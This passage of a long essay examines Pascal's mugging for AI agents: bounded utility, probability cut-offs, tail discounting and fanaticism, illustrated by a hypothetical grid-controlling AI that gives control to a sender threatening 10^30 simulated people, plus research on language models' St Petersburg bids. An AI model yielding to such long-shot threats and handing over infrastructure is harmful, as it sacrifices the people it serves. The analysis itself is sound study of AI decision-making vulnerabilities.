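If the bound B is 10^4, the AI would accept a 9% chance of human extinction to prevent a blackout that kills 1,000 people. If B is 10^30, the message about 10^30 people works again, because the AI counts their deaths as about 6 × 10^29, which makes the expected loss about six billion lives. With B at 10^12, the AI evaluates a disaster on Earth almost exactly as it would with an unbounded function, but the message fails.

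This choice depends on how many people there really are. Suppose that one day 10^15 digital people exist and the AI, with B still at 10^12, has two ways to deal with an accident. The first kills 10^13 of them for certain. The second has a 99.9% chance of killing all 10^15 and a 0.1% chance of killing no one. The AI counts the first as a loss of 0.99995 × 10^12 and the second as an expected loss of 0.999 × 10^12, so it chooses the second. It accepts the near-certain death of everyone because it already regards 10^13 deaths as almost as bad as anything can be.

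A bound made the agent cautious in Mennen's choice between two futures, but it makes the agent reckless when the outcomes are deaths. If nobody knew beforehand which of the digital people would die, each would have a 1% chance of dying under the first plan and a 99.9% chance under the second. They would all prefer the first plan, which the AI rejects. A commenter on Blair's essay cites the philosopher Petra Kosonen for the general objection that an agent with bounded utility can choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas treat a related insensitivity to large stakes as one of three unattractive choices in a trilemma about tiny chances.

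Blair argues for a bound by trying to imagine a perfect world. Each further improvement seems to add less value than the one before, whereas someone who valued only paperclips could always improve the world by adding more of them. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025), which compares ways of deciding when a wager is too far-fetched to take seriously, suggests that this impression may be a failure of imagination, since the diminishing returns people get from extra pleasures may only reflect their present circumstances.

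The objection seems especially strong for harms. It is easy to believe that the billionth improvement to a paradise hardly matters, but much harder to believe that one more death hardly matters because many others have died. A bound of 10^12 lives is a safety measure and probably doesn't describe what anyone values. Its designers would have to raise it if the number of people the AI could really affect came near it.

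### Agents that are already near their bound

In a related puzzle, the *Lifespan Dilemma*, an agent can make a series of trades, each of which vastly lengthens its life but slightly raises its chance of dying at once. An agent whose utility is linear in lifespan accepts every trade. If each trade adds a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the agent is almost certain to be dead after ten million of them. The Alignment Forum's page on the dilemma concludes that avoiding this seems to require either bounding the utility function or giving up expected utility.

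Suppose the agent assigns T years of life a utility of 1 − e^(−T/1000), and each trade multiplies its lifespan by ten. It accepts a trade when it has 10,000 years, because it can still gain about 0.00005 of utility. At 100,000 years it refuses, because it can gain only about 4 × 10^-44.

In a 2012 follow-up to the dilemma, a mugger asks an agent with bounded utility for five dollars and promises it 4^^^^4 years of fun in return. One commenter suggested waiting to mug the agent until it was just short of its maximum utility. With this curve, waiting makes no difference, because as the agent nears its maximum, the five dollars and the promised reward lose value to it in the same proportion. If five dollars would buy the agent one more minute of life, it pays whenever it thinks the chance that the mugger is honest is more than about two in a billion, however long a life it already expects.

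The arithmetic is similar if the bound covers every death that has ever happened anywhere. About a hundred billion people have died on Earth, which is a tenth of B, so each further death has e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its normal weight. But if the AI believes that 50B (5 × 10^13) deaths have occurred across the universe, each further death has e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^-22, of its normal weight.

The AI's response to the grid threat is unchanged, because the weight it gives the 1,000 blackout deaths shrinks by the same factor as the weight it gives the threatened deaths. The danger arises when it compares deaths with something else it values. If it values electricity for its own sake, and the bound doesn't cover electricity, it would let everyone on Earth die to save electricity worth a millionth of a life, because it counts their eight billion deaths as less than two trillionths of one death.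 In an infinite universe, where infinitely many people may have died, further deaths would have no weight.

Other curves make past deaths matter even when the AI compares only deaths. Suppose it counts N deaths as B × N/(N + B), which also levels off at B. After D deaths, an enormous threat succeeds when the difference is above 1,000/(D + B). This threshold is 10^-9 when there have been hardly any deaths, and falls to about 2 × 10^-11 after 50 × B deaths. An AI that refused a threat with a difference of 10^-10 could then give in after learning how many people had died on distant planets. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raised a version of this problem in 2020. It is known as the Egyptology objection, because an agent might have to study the lives of ancient Egyptians before deciding what to do today.

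*How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, a forum discussion of the same difficulty, considers agents who don't know how close they are to the bound. Suppose the grid AI, with the exponential curve, is almost certain that 50B people have died but gives a one-in-a-million chance to hardly anyone having died. Further deaths have a weight of 2 × 10^-22 if the 50B have died and about 1 if hardly anyone has, so nearly all of the average weight comes from the unlikely case. A sender therefore only needs a story that is believable in that case. If the difference is 10^-8 there and zero otherwise, the overall difference is only 10^-14, but the AI still obeys, although its threshold was supposed to be 10^-9.

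If the AI ignored past deaths and applied the bound separately to the effects of each decision, a sender could give a threat more weight by splitting it. The AI would count a single threat to 10^15 people as 10^12 lives, but 1,000 threats to 10^12 people each as about 6 × 10^14 lives in total. The same discussion raises the possibility that bounding the differences between options in this way could give an agent circular preferences, which others could exploit. It would be safer to keep a single running total from the time the AI is switched on. A large enough real disaster would still use up most of the bound, and the AI would then care much less about the next one.

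### An AI that is unsure whether its utility is bounded

An AI might not know its own utility function for certain. For example, its designers might tell it to work out what humans value, and humans disagree about whether every death counts equally.

Suppose the grid AI gives a probability of one in a million to utility being linear, and otherwise thinks the bound of 10^12 is right. If it averages the two views, with one death counting the same under both when few people are at risk, the linear view contributes

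10^-6 × 10^-20 × 10^30 = 10^4 lives

to the expected loss from refusing the original threat. The cost of obeying is still 1,000 lives, so the AI hands over the grid, although it is 99.9999% sure that its utility is bounded. An average of a bounded function and an unbounded one is unbounded, however little weight the unbounded one gets.

The same thing can happen if the AI is certain that there is a bound but unsure where it is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to a bound of 10^12, 1/4 to 10^13, 1/8 to 10^14, and so on. Each possibility adds five times as much to the greatest possible loss as the one before, so the average is unbounded even though every function in it is bounded. For the average to be bounded, the probabilities must fall faster than the bounds rise.

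A sender could take advantage of this without making his simulation any more believable. If the AI gave linear utility only one chance in a billion, the linear view would add ten lives to the expected loss, and the AI would refuse. The sender could then name a larger number or give the AI a good philosophical argument that every death matters equally. Many people already accept that argument, so it would be odd for a careful AI to give it less than one chance in a million of being right.

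*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* describes another way an AI with bounded utility could face unlimited stakes. The AI might care whether its future preferences are satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. Someone could then threaten to hack into it, make it hate thumbtacks without limit, and produce thumbtacks. One response is to apply a bounded function to the total of everything the AI cares about, including its future preferences. According to the post, this works, but it is odd to put a limit on experiences that would matter to the AI without limit when it had them.

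A bound on the total would also deal with uncertainty about whether utility is linear, if the AI applied the bound after averaging the different views. The AI could remain unsure whether every death counts equally, but the sender could not raise the stakes above B in either case. The AI could instead act only on the most probable view. That would stop the sender as long as the AI thought bounded utility more likely than not, but an argument that raised the AI's probability for linear utility from 49% to 51% would remove all protection.

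The AI's designers have the same doubts as the AI. A participant in an earlier discussion of bounded utility thought it risky to build a bound into an AI even if human values have one, because an AI that really could help 3^^^3 people should do so. Missing such an opportunity would be terrible, but an AI without a bound would also act on every false claim to offer one, and false claims are likely to be far more common.

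## What it costs to ignore tiny chances of vast harm (2019–2024)

Instead of bounding the AI's utility, its designers could have it ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed this in a letter of 1714, and Monton (2019) revived it as Nicolausian discounting in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. He recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved.

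If the grid AI ignores every probability below 10^-9, the message about 10^30 people has no effect, because the AI treats the 10^-20 difference in probability as zero. The sender gains nothing by naming 3^^^^3 people instead. The AI still gives in to the intruder in the data centre, whose threat it has good reason to believe. It also refuses a stranger who wants five dollars when the difference is only 10^-14, whereas the AI with a bound of 10^12 lives would pay him if he threatened enough people.

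Ignoring tiny probabilities is roughly how a sensible person treats a threatening message, and it means the designers don't have to decide how many deaths are too many to care about. But it is hard to specify which probabilities the rule should apply to, and the designers must do so.

### Dividing risks and adding them up

The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Pascal’s Mugging* points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. An AI that ignored probabilities below 10^-9 would act on this risk if it considered a century at a time, but not if it considered a minute at a time.

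One can divide outcomes in the same way. The 100,000 people in the data centre could die in an enormous number of different orders, each with a probability far below 10^-9. An AI that treated each order as a separate outcome would ignore an intruder it could see at the controls.

Small risks also add up over many decisions. Suppose that each time the AI reroutes power, there is a 5 × 10^-10 chance of a blackout that kills 1,000 people. A check costing a hundredth of a cent would prevent the blackout, but the AI never runs it. If the AI reroutes power ten billion times a year, skipping the checks saves a million dollars a year but leads to about 5,000 deaths.

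Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a more careful rule called tail discounting. The AI ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ones, up to a total probability of 10^-9 at each end, except to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely no longer affects which ones the AI ignores, because the cutoff applies to the total probability of all outcomes at least as extreme.

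Tail discounting fails when the disaster is already fairly likely. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody will shut down a simulation of 10^30 people even if it complies, and that refusing the sender would raise this chance by 10^-20. Ignoring the worst 10^-9 of each option removes the same amount from both, so the difference of 10^-20 remains. With 10^30 lives at stake, refusing still adds ten billion expected deaths, so the AI hands over the grid.

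The AI could avoid this by ignoring the situations in which its choice matters, if they are improbable enough, instead of ignoring improbable outcomes. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines several rules that discount states of the world in this way. A simple version leads to circular preferences. Suppose two senders each threaten a different group of 10^30 people. Each threat has a 6 × 10^-10 chance of being real, at most one is real, and obeying either sender causes 1,000 deaths.

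- Refusing both senders is better than obeying one, because the choice matters only if that sender's threat is real, which is improbable enough to ignore.
- Obeying one is better than obeying both, for the same reason.
- Obeying both is better than refusing both, because this choice matters if either threat is real, and that has a probability of 1.2 × 10^-9.

An AI with tail discounting has no such circle, but it obeys exactly one of the senders and doesn't care which.

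Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule produces either cyclic preferences or verdicts about as fanatical as the ones its supporters wanted to avoid, even if the cut-off varies with the context.

### Just above the cut-off

A sender whose threat has a probability of 10^-20 needs evidence of 10^11 to 1, or about 37 bits, to raise it to the cut-off. Once the threat passes the cut-off, nothing limits what he can demand, because the AI's utility is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas make the same complaint about a cut-off of 0.00001, arguing that giving up everything for a 0.000011 chance of something vast is hardly more sensible than doing so for a 0.00001 chance.

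Tail discounting also leads to strange choices near the cut-off. An AI that had to choose between a 0.99 × 10^-9 chance of killing everyone on Earth and a 1.01 × 10^-9 chance of killing one person would choose the first. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent who gives a possibility zero probability won't take any bet on it. The AI wouldn't pay a cent for a 10^-10 chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth, even though that chance is worth 0.8 lives in expectation.

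Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, proposes that designers of AI agents combine a cut-off with bounded utility and well-calibrated priors. The bound would limit what a sender gains by getting past the cut-off. But a bound of 10^12 lives already protects as well as the cut-off does against demands that would sacrifice 1,000 lives, so the cut-off helps only with demands that would sacrifice fewer.

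### Paying for a lock

Kosonen thinks the hardest challenge of this kind for people who discount small probabilities is what she calls the Independence Money Pump. Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, requires someone who prefers X to Y to also prefer a 1% chance of X to a 1% chance of Y, if the other 99% is the same in both cases. An agent with a cut-off can violate this, because taking 1% of a probability may push it below the cut-off.

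Suppose the AI knows that a random draw gives a 1% chance that a sender will threaten it tomorrow. If the threat comes, refusing would carry a 10^-8 chance that 10^12 people die, and obeying would kill 1,000. Today the chance of the larger disaster is only 10^-10, which is below the AI's cut-off, so the AI ignores it and prefers to refuse. If the threat comes, the chance rises to 10^-8, which is above the cut-off, and the AI will prefer to obey.

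If the AI foresees that it will obey tomorrow, it will pay a locksmith today to put the controls out of its reach. From today's point of view, obeying would lose ten lives in expectation, so the AI will pay any amount worth less than that to prevent it. Yet it could get the same result for free by refusing tomorrow.

One reply that Kosonen considers is resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. A resolute AI that plans to refuse a threat tomorrow will refuse it without needing a lock to stop it from giving in. Another reply is self-regulation, which roughly means avoiding choices that the AI can foresee will lead to exploitation. Resoluteness seems natural for an AI with a policy-based decision theory, but the AI would then ignore a 10^-8 chance of disaster that it would have acted on if the threat had come without warning.

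An AI that kept to a plan it made when first switched on might do much worse. The chance that this intruder would break into this data centre on this day was probably below 10^-9, so the AI would have made no serious plan for him. It could plan for all intruders together, but its designers would then have to decide again which risks to group.

The money pump itself doesn't seem a strong reason to reject a cut-off. The AI loses less than ten lives each round, and an exploiter has to know the cut-off and arrange a suitable draw. An AI without protection loses 1,000 lives to the grid message, and the exploiter only has to send it.

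### A chain of 5,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three serious faults. They begin with a case like the Lifespan Dilemma, in which a devil persuades a dying person to make 50,000 trades and the person dies that night.

A shorter chain of trades shows the same thing. Suppose the AI can rescue a million people for certain. Each trade multiplies the number rescued by ten but multiplies the chance of success by 0.99, and if the rescue fails, nobody survives.

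| Trades accepted | People rescued if it works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^6 | 1 |
| 1 | 10^7 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10^106 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10^1006 | 4 × 10^-5 |
| 5,000 | 10^5006 | 1.5 × 10^-22 |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but the last row looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call an AI that accepts every trade reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. An AI that stops somewhere is timid, since it turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. An AI could also judge each trade an improvement but the last row no better than the first. Its preferences are then not transitive, meaning that it can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. If it also prefers the first row to the last, someone could charge it a small fee for each of the 5,000 trades and another to return to the start, then repeat the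 cycle.

A cut-off makes the AI timid only after many trades. With a cut-off of 10^-9, it accepts 2,061 trades and then stops, with about a one in a billion chance of rescuing anyone. If the AI instead values rescues with the curve and bound of 10^12 from the previous section, it stops after seven trades, with a 93% chance of rescuing 10^13 people. That is far more sensible, though the AI would refuse to risk another 1% even to rescue 10^5006 people.

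Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to answer anyone who defends stopping on the grounds that even a slight drop in the chance of an enormous good is a serious loss. The raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An improved machine saves 10,000, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each machine seems clearly better than the one before. After 1,000 improvements the machine saves 10^1003 people, or nobody if it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Timid theories imply that at least one such series of improvements does not make things better overall.

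For a threatened AI, the chain of trades runs in the other direction. Suppose refusing carries a 1.5 × 10^-22 chance that 10^5006 people die. In each trade, the AI can cut the number of deaths by nine-tenths if it accepts a relative rise of about 1% in their probability. After 5,000 such trades, a million people die for certain. If every trade is an improvement and preferences are transitive, the AI should kill a million people to avoid the original tiny chance. An AI that refuses to do this must at some point prefer ten times as many deaths to a slightly higher probability of the smaller number.

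Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend for harms than for benefits, which is a real objection to both a cut-off and a bound. But designers have to accept timidity or give up transitivity if they want the AI to ignore the grid message without lowering the probability it assigns to the sender's story.

Recklessness causes problems beyond obeying muggers. A reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff, as long as it thinks infinite payoffs are better than finite ones. The sender could then claim to have infinitely many people, instead of a number written with up-arrows. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were obsessed with infinity, they would still spend nearly everything on looking for it instead of building a utopia, for as long as any doubt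 remained.

### The case for fanaticism

Kosonen begins her thesis with a dialogue that shows how bad fanaticism could be. Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin for Pascal every fifty years. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. If it lands heads, Satan creates a million times Graham's number of happy planets, where Graham's number is far larger than 3^^^^3. The chance of heads in any of the 20 million tosses before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable is one in Graham's number. Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous, almost certainly condemning everyone to a billion years of torture.

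*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism anyway, because the alternatives are worse. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many simulated people to live blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option even if that chance is one in 10^100, and that the same is true for a large enough finite number of lives.

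Wilkinson answers the obvious objection, that this is absurd, by arguing that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are good reasons to distrust the feeling that some chance is too small to matter. They are weaker reasons to distrust people's horror at Satan's offer, because a person who understands the odds can still feel it.

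Wilkinson's argument from sensitivity is more troubling for a cut-off. Someone who rejects fanaticism has to either rank similar choices inconsistently at different scales or sometimes prefer a minuscule benefit to an astronomical one that is very slightly less likely. He also develops the Egyptology objection, which applies to both cut-offs and bounds.

Suppose refusing a demand carries a 10^-10 chance that 10^14 people die, and obeying kills 1,000 people. An AI that uses tail discounting with a cut-off of 10^-9 ignores that chance and refuses. It then learns that a disaster in a distant galaxy, which it cannot affect, has killed between zero and 10^24 people, with every number equally likely. The total number of deaths is now so uncertain that another 10^14 would hardly ever move it into the extreme range that the AI ignores. The AI therefore counts the threatened deaths at nearly their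 full expected value of 10,000 lives, and obeys. A fanatical AI that adds up expected lives would obey both before and after the news.

Wilkinson also raises what he calls the Indology objection. People who reject fanaticism may know which option they would choose if they learned more about remote events, yet choose differently without that knowledge.

In 2023 the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied that the general principles behind these two objections conflict with fanaticism itself. The conflict appears in a gamble like St Petersburg, where the number of survivors, W, is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under one plan, W people survive here and the same number survive in a distant galaxy. Under another, a coin flip decides which place has 2 survivors and which has 2W.

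Each place has the same odds under both plans, because an even chance of 2 and an even chance of 2W gives 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If we should ignore the distant galaxy when judging what happens here, the plans are equally good. But the second plan always saves two more people in total, 2W + 2 instead of 2W. So anyone who adds up lives and thinks only the odds matter can't accept, as a general rule, that distant events never matter.

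The principle behind the Indology objection, that we should always choose as we know we would after learning more, has a similar problem. Beckstead and Thomas describe two independent St Petersburg gambles. Whatever the result of either one, a reckless agent would rather have the other gamble than that result. The principle therefore implies that each gamble is better than the other.

Russell concluded that restricted versions of these principles support fanaticism, that the general versions count against it, and that every consistent view is very strange. Wilkinson (*Egyptology and Fanaticism*, 2023) maintains that the premises of his Egyptology argument can still be defended. Russell's reply seems right about the general principles, but it doesn't make the cut-off any more attractive, because one piece of irrelevant news still changed the AI's answer.

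Designers also have to deal with St Petersburg gambles. De Blanc's theorem suggests that an AI with unbounded utility and a simplicity prior would meet something like them in every decision. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that ordinary expected value theory fails when applied to the probabilities our evidence supports, although a strong enough extension could succeed. A designer who chose fanaticism would therefore have to find such an extension and accept that the AI would obey the sender.

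### Danger without a mugger

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) is a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue without magic powers. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that humanity will die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the brewery, which also makes the only vaccine, needs another £2 for its electricity bill.

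Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the combined probability is one in a quadrillion (10^-15). If humanity survives, about ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early. This reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still very good value for £2.

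The stranger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will "mug" him for the rest of his life. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he supports the other, its bright orange packaging might one day put a politician in a dangerous mood. Pascal suggests treating such risks as equal, but the stranger answers that even the smallest difference between them decides where he should shop.

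*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) offers a "many muggers" reply, in which rewards that nobody has mentioned offset the one a mugger describes. Like the cancellation arguments against the original threat, this reply works only if the two sides balance almost exactly.

With a cut-off of 10^-9, Pascal could drink without worrying about tiny chances of vast harm. But he would also ignore real but tiny effects on humanity's survival, even if billions of people had similar effects every day. Without a cut-off, the grid AI could neglect the electricity supply because of a remote connection between a transformer and a nuclear war, and a policy of refusing threats wouldn't prevent this.

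### Allowing for mistaken probabilities

A natural defence of the cut-off is that nobody can reliably estimate such small probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) examines this defence in another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, in which Pascal's friend Arnauld urges him to plan for his own mistakes.

Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his guess is no better than a coin toss. Whatever he guesses, the true probability averages about 5 × 10^-17. A mugger asks for Pascal's guess, then offers enough happy days in exchange for his wallet to give an apparent return of 50%.

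If Pascal guesses that the chance of the mugger keeping his promise is 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. These are really worth only 0.75 days in expectation, less than the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500 days in expectation. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest.

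Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and always use the average. Arnauld agrees, but says that real guesses are worth something and people can misjudge how much. In his second model, Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. This makes his guesses too high on average, because the average of 10^-14, 10^-15 and 10^-16 is about 3.7 × 10^-15, well above the middle value. Pascal should scale down his higher estimates, but only by a finite factor, so a large enough offer still persuades him. He should scale up a surprisingly low estimate, because it is probably too low.

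This weakens the case for a cut-off. An AI that doubts its estimate of 10^-20 has more reason to raise it than to round it down to zero, since the estimate could be too low by many orders of magnitude but too high by at most 10^-20. In Russell's simple model, the AI would act on a probability of 5 × 10^-17, which raises the expected loss of refusing the grid message from 10^10 lives to 5 × 10^13. Designers who want a cut-off need to defend it as a rule for decisions, because they can't derive it from the AI's uncertainty alone.

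### Near-certain disbelief

The AI can also refuse because the sender is almost certainly lying, and become more certain of this the more he claims. If the probability it assigns to the threat falls at least in proportion to the stakes, as it does under a leverage penalty, the AI can keep maximising expected utility without a probability cut-off. It will still accept some ordinary long shots. In a close election, for example, one vote might have about a one in N chance of deciding the result for N people, which can make voting worthwhile.

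Critics call this dogmatic, because it means choosing beliefs for the sake of the decisions they lead to. Defenders answer that all learning from experience depends on some assumption that no evidence supports. Someone who starts by treating every sequence of coin tosses as equally likely must still give the next toss an even chance of heads after seeing 99 heads in a row. To expect another head, she must have favoured simple patterns from the start. If we may assume that simple patterns are more likely because we couldn't manage without that assumption, perhaps we may assume for the same reason that strangers don't control 10^30 lives.

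The comparison is only partly fair. An AI needs some preference among patterns to learn anything, but it doesn't need extreme disbelief in large stakes to protect itself, because it could limit its utility instead. The usefulness of an assumption also doesn't show that it is true, since many other assumptions would make learning possible, including a preference for simplicity with an exception for one strange hypothesis.

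Designers who make an AI nearly certain that claims of vast harm are false accept that it may be wrong about the world, just as Yudkowsky's physicist may be when he rejects a good theory because it would make him too important. How much this matters depends on how strong the disbelief is. About 100 bits of evidence could overcome a prior of 10^-30, but no amount of evidence could overcome a probability of exactly zero, which some defenders would give to infinite stakes.

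## Whether present AI systems resemble the imagined maximiser (2020–2026)

The grid AI obeys the message about 10^30 people because it maximises expected utility and sets no limit on how much the stakes can count. A real AI learns most of how it makes decisions in training, which might not produce either feature.

### Whether training would produce a maximiser

The best-known reason to expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility is that other agents can exploit AI that doesn't. Suppose an AI with an apple prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. Someone can charge it a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has its apple back and is three pennies poorer. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, and a competent AI shouldn't lose money like this. So, according to this argument, advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility,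 because any agent that doesn't is open to some series of trades that guarantees a loss. Steve Omohundro suggested an argument of this kind in 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects all of the argument's premises. The theorem behind the argument requires an agent's preferences to meet four conditions. One is continuity, and nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates it. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires it to give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is low enough. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. This is odd, but the agent does remove a risk of C with each penny.

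One such agent is an AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A stranger might promise it infinite value in return for £100. Bales replies that the AI would have to compare this offer with other ways of using £100 to pursue infinite value, and that paying the stranger, who may be lying, probably wouldn't be the best. The AI may then refuse to pay the stranger, but it would still spend the money on some other remote chance of infinite value.

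An AI that counts every death equally can satisfy all four conditions for gambles with finitely many outcomes and still hand over the grid in response to a finite threat. Continuity requires the AI to refuse a threat of any given number of deaths if the probability is low enough, but the sender can always name a larger number. Training that removed every inconsistency from an AI's preferences could therefore leave it vulnerable to long-shot threats, and wouldn't protect it from credible ones. Bales points out that fraudsters use false information and nations threaten force, and neither method depends on the victim having inconsistent preferences.

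Bales also doubts that training would remove every inconsistency. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X even if each member is consistent. Perhaps hardly anyone can exploit this. Full consistency also takes computing power and effort that developers could put to better use, such as teaching the AI about financial markets. Bales accepts only that training will push AI towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations it is likely to meet. It is unlikely to meet messages about 10^30 simulated people, so the argument is little help in predicting how a trained AI would respond to them.

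His last objection is that one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. The AI that paid for three swaps might value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. An AI that deleted every threat unread would be a maximiser if its utility function gave enough weight to deleting threats. So to predict how an AI will respond to a threat, we need to know what it values. Bales mentions a possible AI that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, with no limit on the number. A sender could threaten to prevent 10^30 wins. If the AI only wanted to win one tournament, the sender could threaten to take away much less.

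### Weaknesses that a capable AI might keep

Even a very intelligent AI might not see that obeying the message was foolish. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent AI could make obviously bad decisions in unusual situations. He defines an Achilles heel as a lasting weakness that designers or training can introduce, and that causes failures in rare situations but does little harm the rest of the time. He describes nine candidates, three of which bear on threats.

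One weakness is the willingness to pay any finite price for the St Petersburg gamble. An AI with this weakness would also keep giving up whatever it had won, plus a fee, to play again for ever. Casper thinks some common reinforcement learning methods, in which an AI learns from rewards, could leave the weakness in place. These methods value a situation by adding up the rewards the AI expects from then on, giving less weight to later ones. If the rewards grow faster than the weights shrink, the sum doesn't converge.

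Another weakness is judging each threat only after it arrives. Many training methods credit an action only with the rewards that follow it. An AI in training that received the blackmail letter from Yudkowsky and Soares's example would learn to pay, because paying is followed by a smaller loss than refusing. Refusing would get no credit for the letters that a policy of refusing would have prevented. Casper suggests that training could push an AI towards policy-based decisions if it credited each action with the rewards of the whole episode, including those received before the action.

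The third is an AI's belief that it is in a simulation, which would make it cautious about displeasing whoever runs the simulation. Developers could encourage the belief by telling the AI that they had simulated its predecessors before releasing them. Casper regards this mainly as a way to control dangerous AI, but warns that the belief may fade if no simulator ever intervenes.

His argument is theoretical, and he accepts that an AI might follow no single decision theory, or might learn of a weakness and build a successor without it. De Blanc's theorem also suggests that pure naive decision theory would make a poor Achilles heel, because it would fail in ordinary decisions too. An AI that considers only a few hypotheses at a time could more plausibly have this weakness. It could run the grid well for years, then multiply a tiny probability by 10^30 the first time somebody raised a hypothesis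 with stakes that large.

### Language models and the St Petersburg gamble

Today's most prominent AI systems are language models, which learn to predict text and usually receive further training to follow instructions. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 of them how much they would pay to play a St Petersburg gamble whose smallest prize was $2. Each model had to answer with a single number. It answered ten times at the setting that makes answers least random and 30 times at a more random one, and the researchers took the median for each setting.

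An agent that valued every dollar equally would pay any price. Only three of the 28 models gave an infinite answer at the less random setting, and two at the other. The median bids were $20 and $10, close to what people usually offer.

The researchers then changed the game to see whether the models would keep bidding as people do. The table shows how many of the 28 models made bids that the researchers classed as following the game's mathematics to its limit.

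| Change to the game | Bid at the limit | Less random setting | More random setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game ends after 20 tosses | $21, the expected winnings | 25 | 26 |
| The player has $10,000 and plays 100 times | $100 a game, which uses all the money | 15 | 13 |
| The player has $100, or $10,000 | nearly all of it | 13 | 13 |
| The player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | an extreme amount | 0 | 0 |

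Ending the game after 20 tosses can only reduce the winnings, so nobody should pay more for the shorter game than for the original. Many of the models offered about twice as much for the shorter game. They seem to have given a conventional small number when the expected winnings were infinite, and to have calculated the answer when they were finite. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model can make bids similar to a person's without reasoning the way a person does.

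This makes the low bids in the original game less reassuring. A threat against 3^^^^3 people resembles that game, since nobody can do the calculation. The message about 10^30 people is more like the shorter game, because a sender can suggest a probability of 10^-20 and invite the AI to multiply. A model that dismissed the first threat might obey the second. The experiment doesn't settle this, because $21 is a small sum and no probability in the shorter game is below about one in a million. But 13 models offered nearly everything they had for a gamble that usually pays less than $10, so their caution in the original game was easily overcome.

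Asking the models to imagine they were human made their results a little more human-like. At the less random setting, the number of human-like results in the four changed games rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, while 73 results stayed in the same category. The researchers also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction training. The trained versions bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, but 30 of 42 response patterns stayed in the same category. Instruction training apparently lowers bids more reliably than it changes how a model arrives at them.

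The models mostly had extended reasoning switched off and could answer only with a number. A model that reasons before answering might avoid offering more for a worse game. The human benchmark also came from earlier research, since no people played these versions alongside the models.

### Wording and imitation

An expected utility maximiser treats a threat to kill a million people if it refuses the same as an offer to save a million if it obeys, provided the outcomes and probabilities are the same. People often respond to the two differently. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

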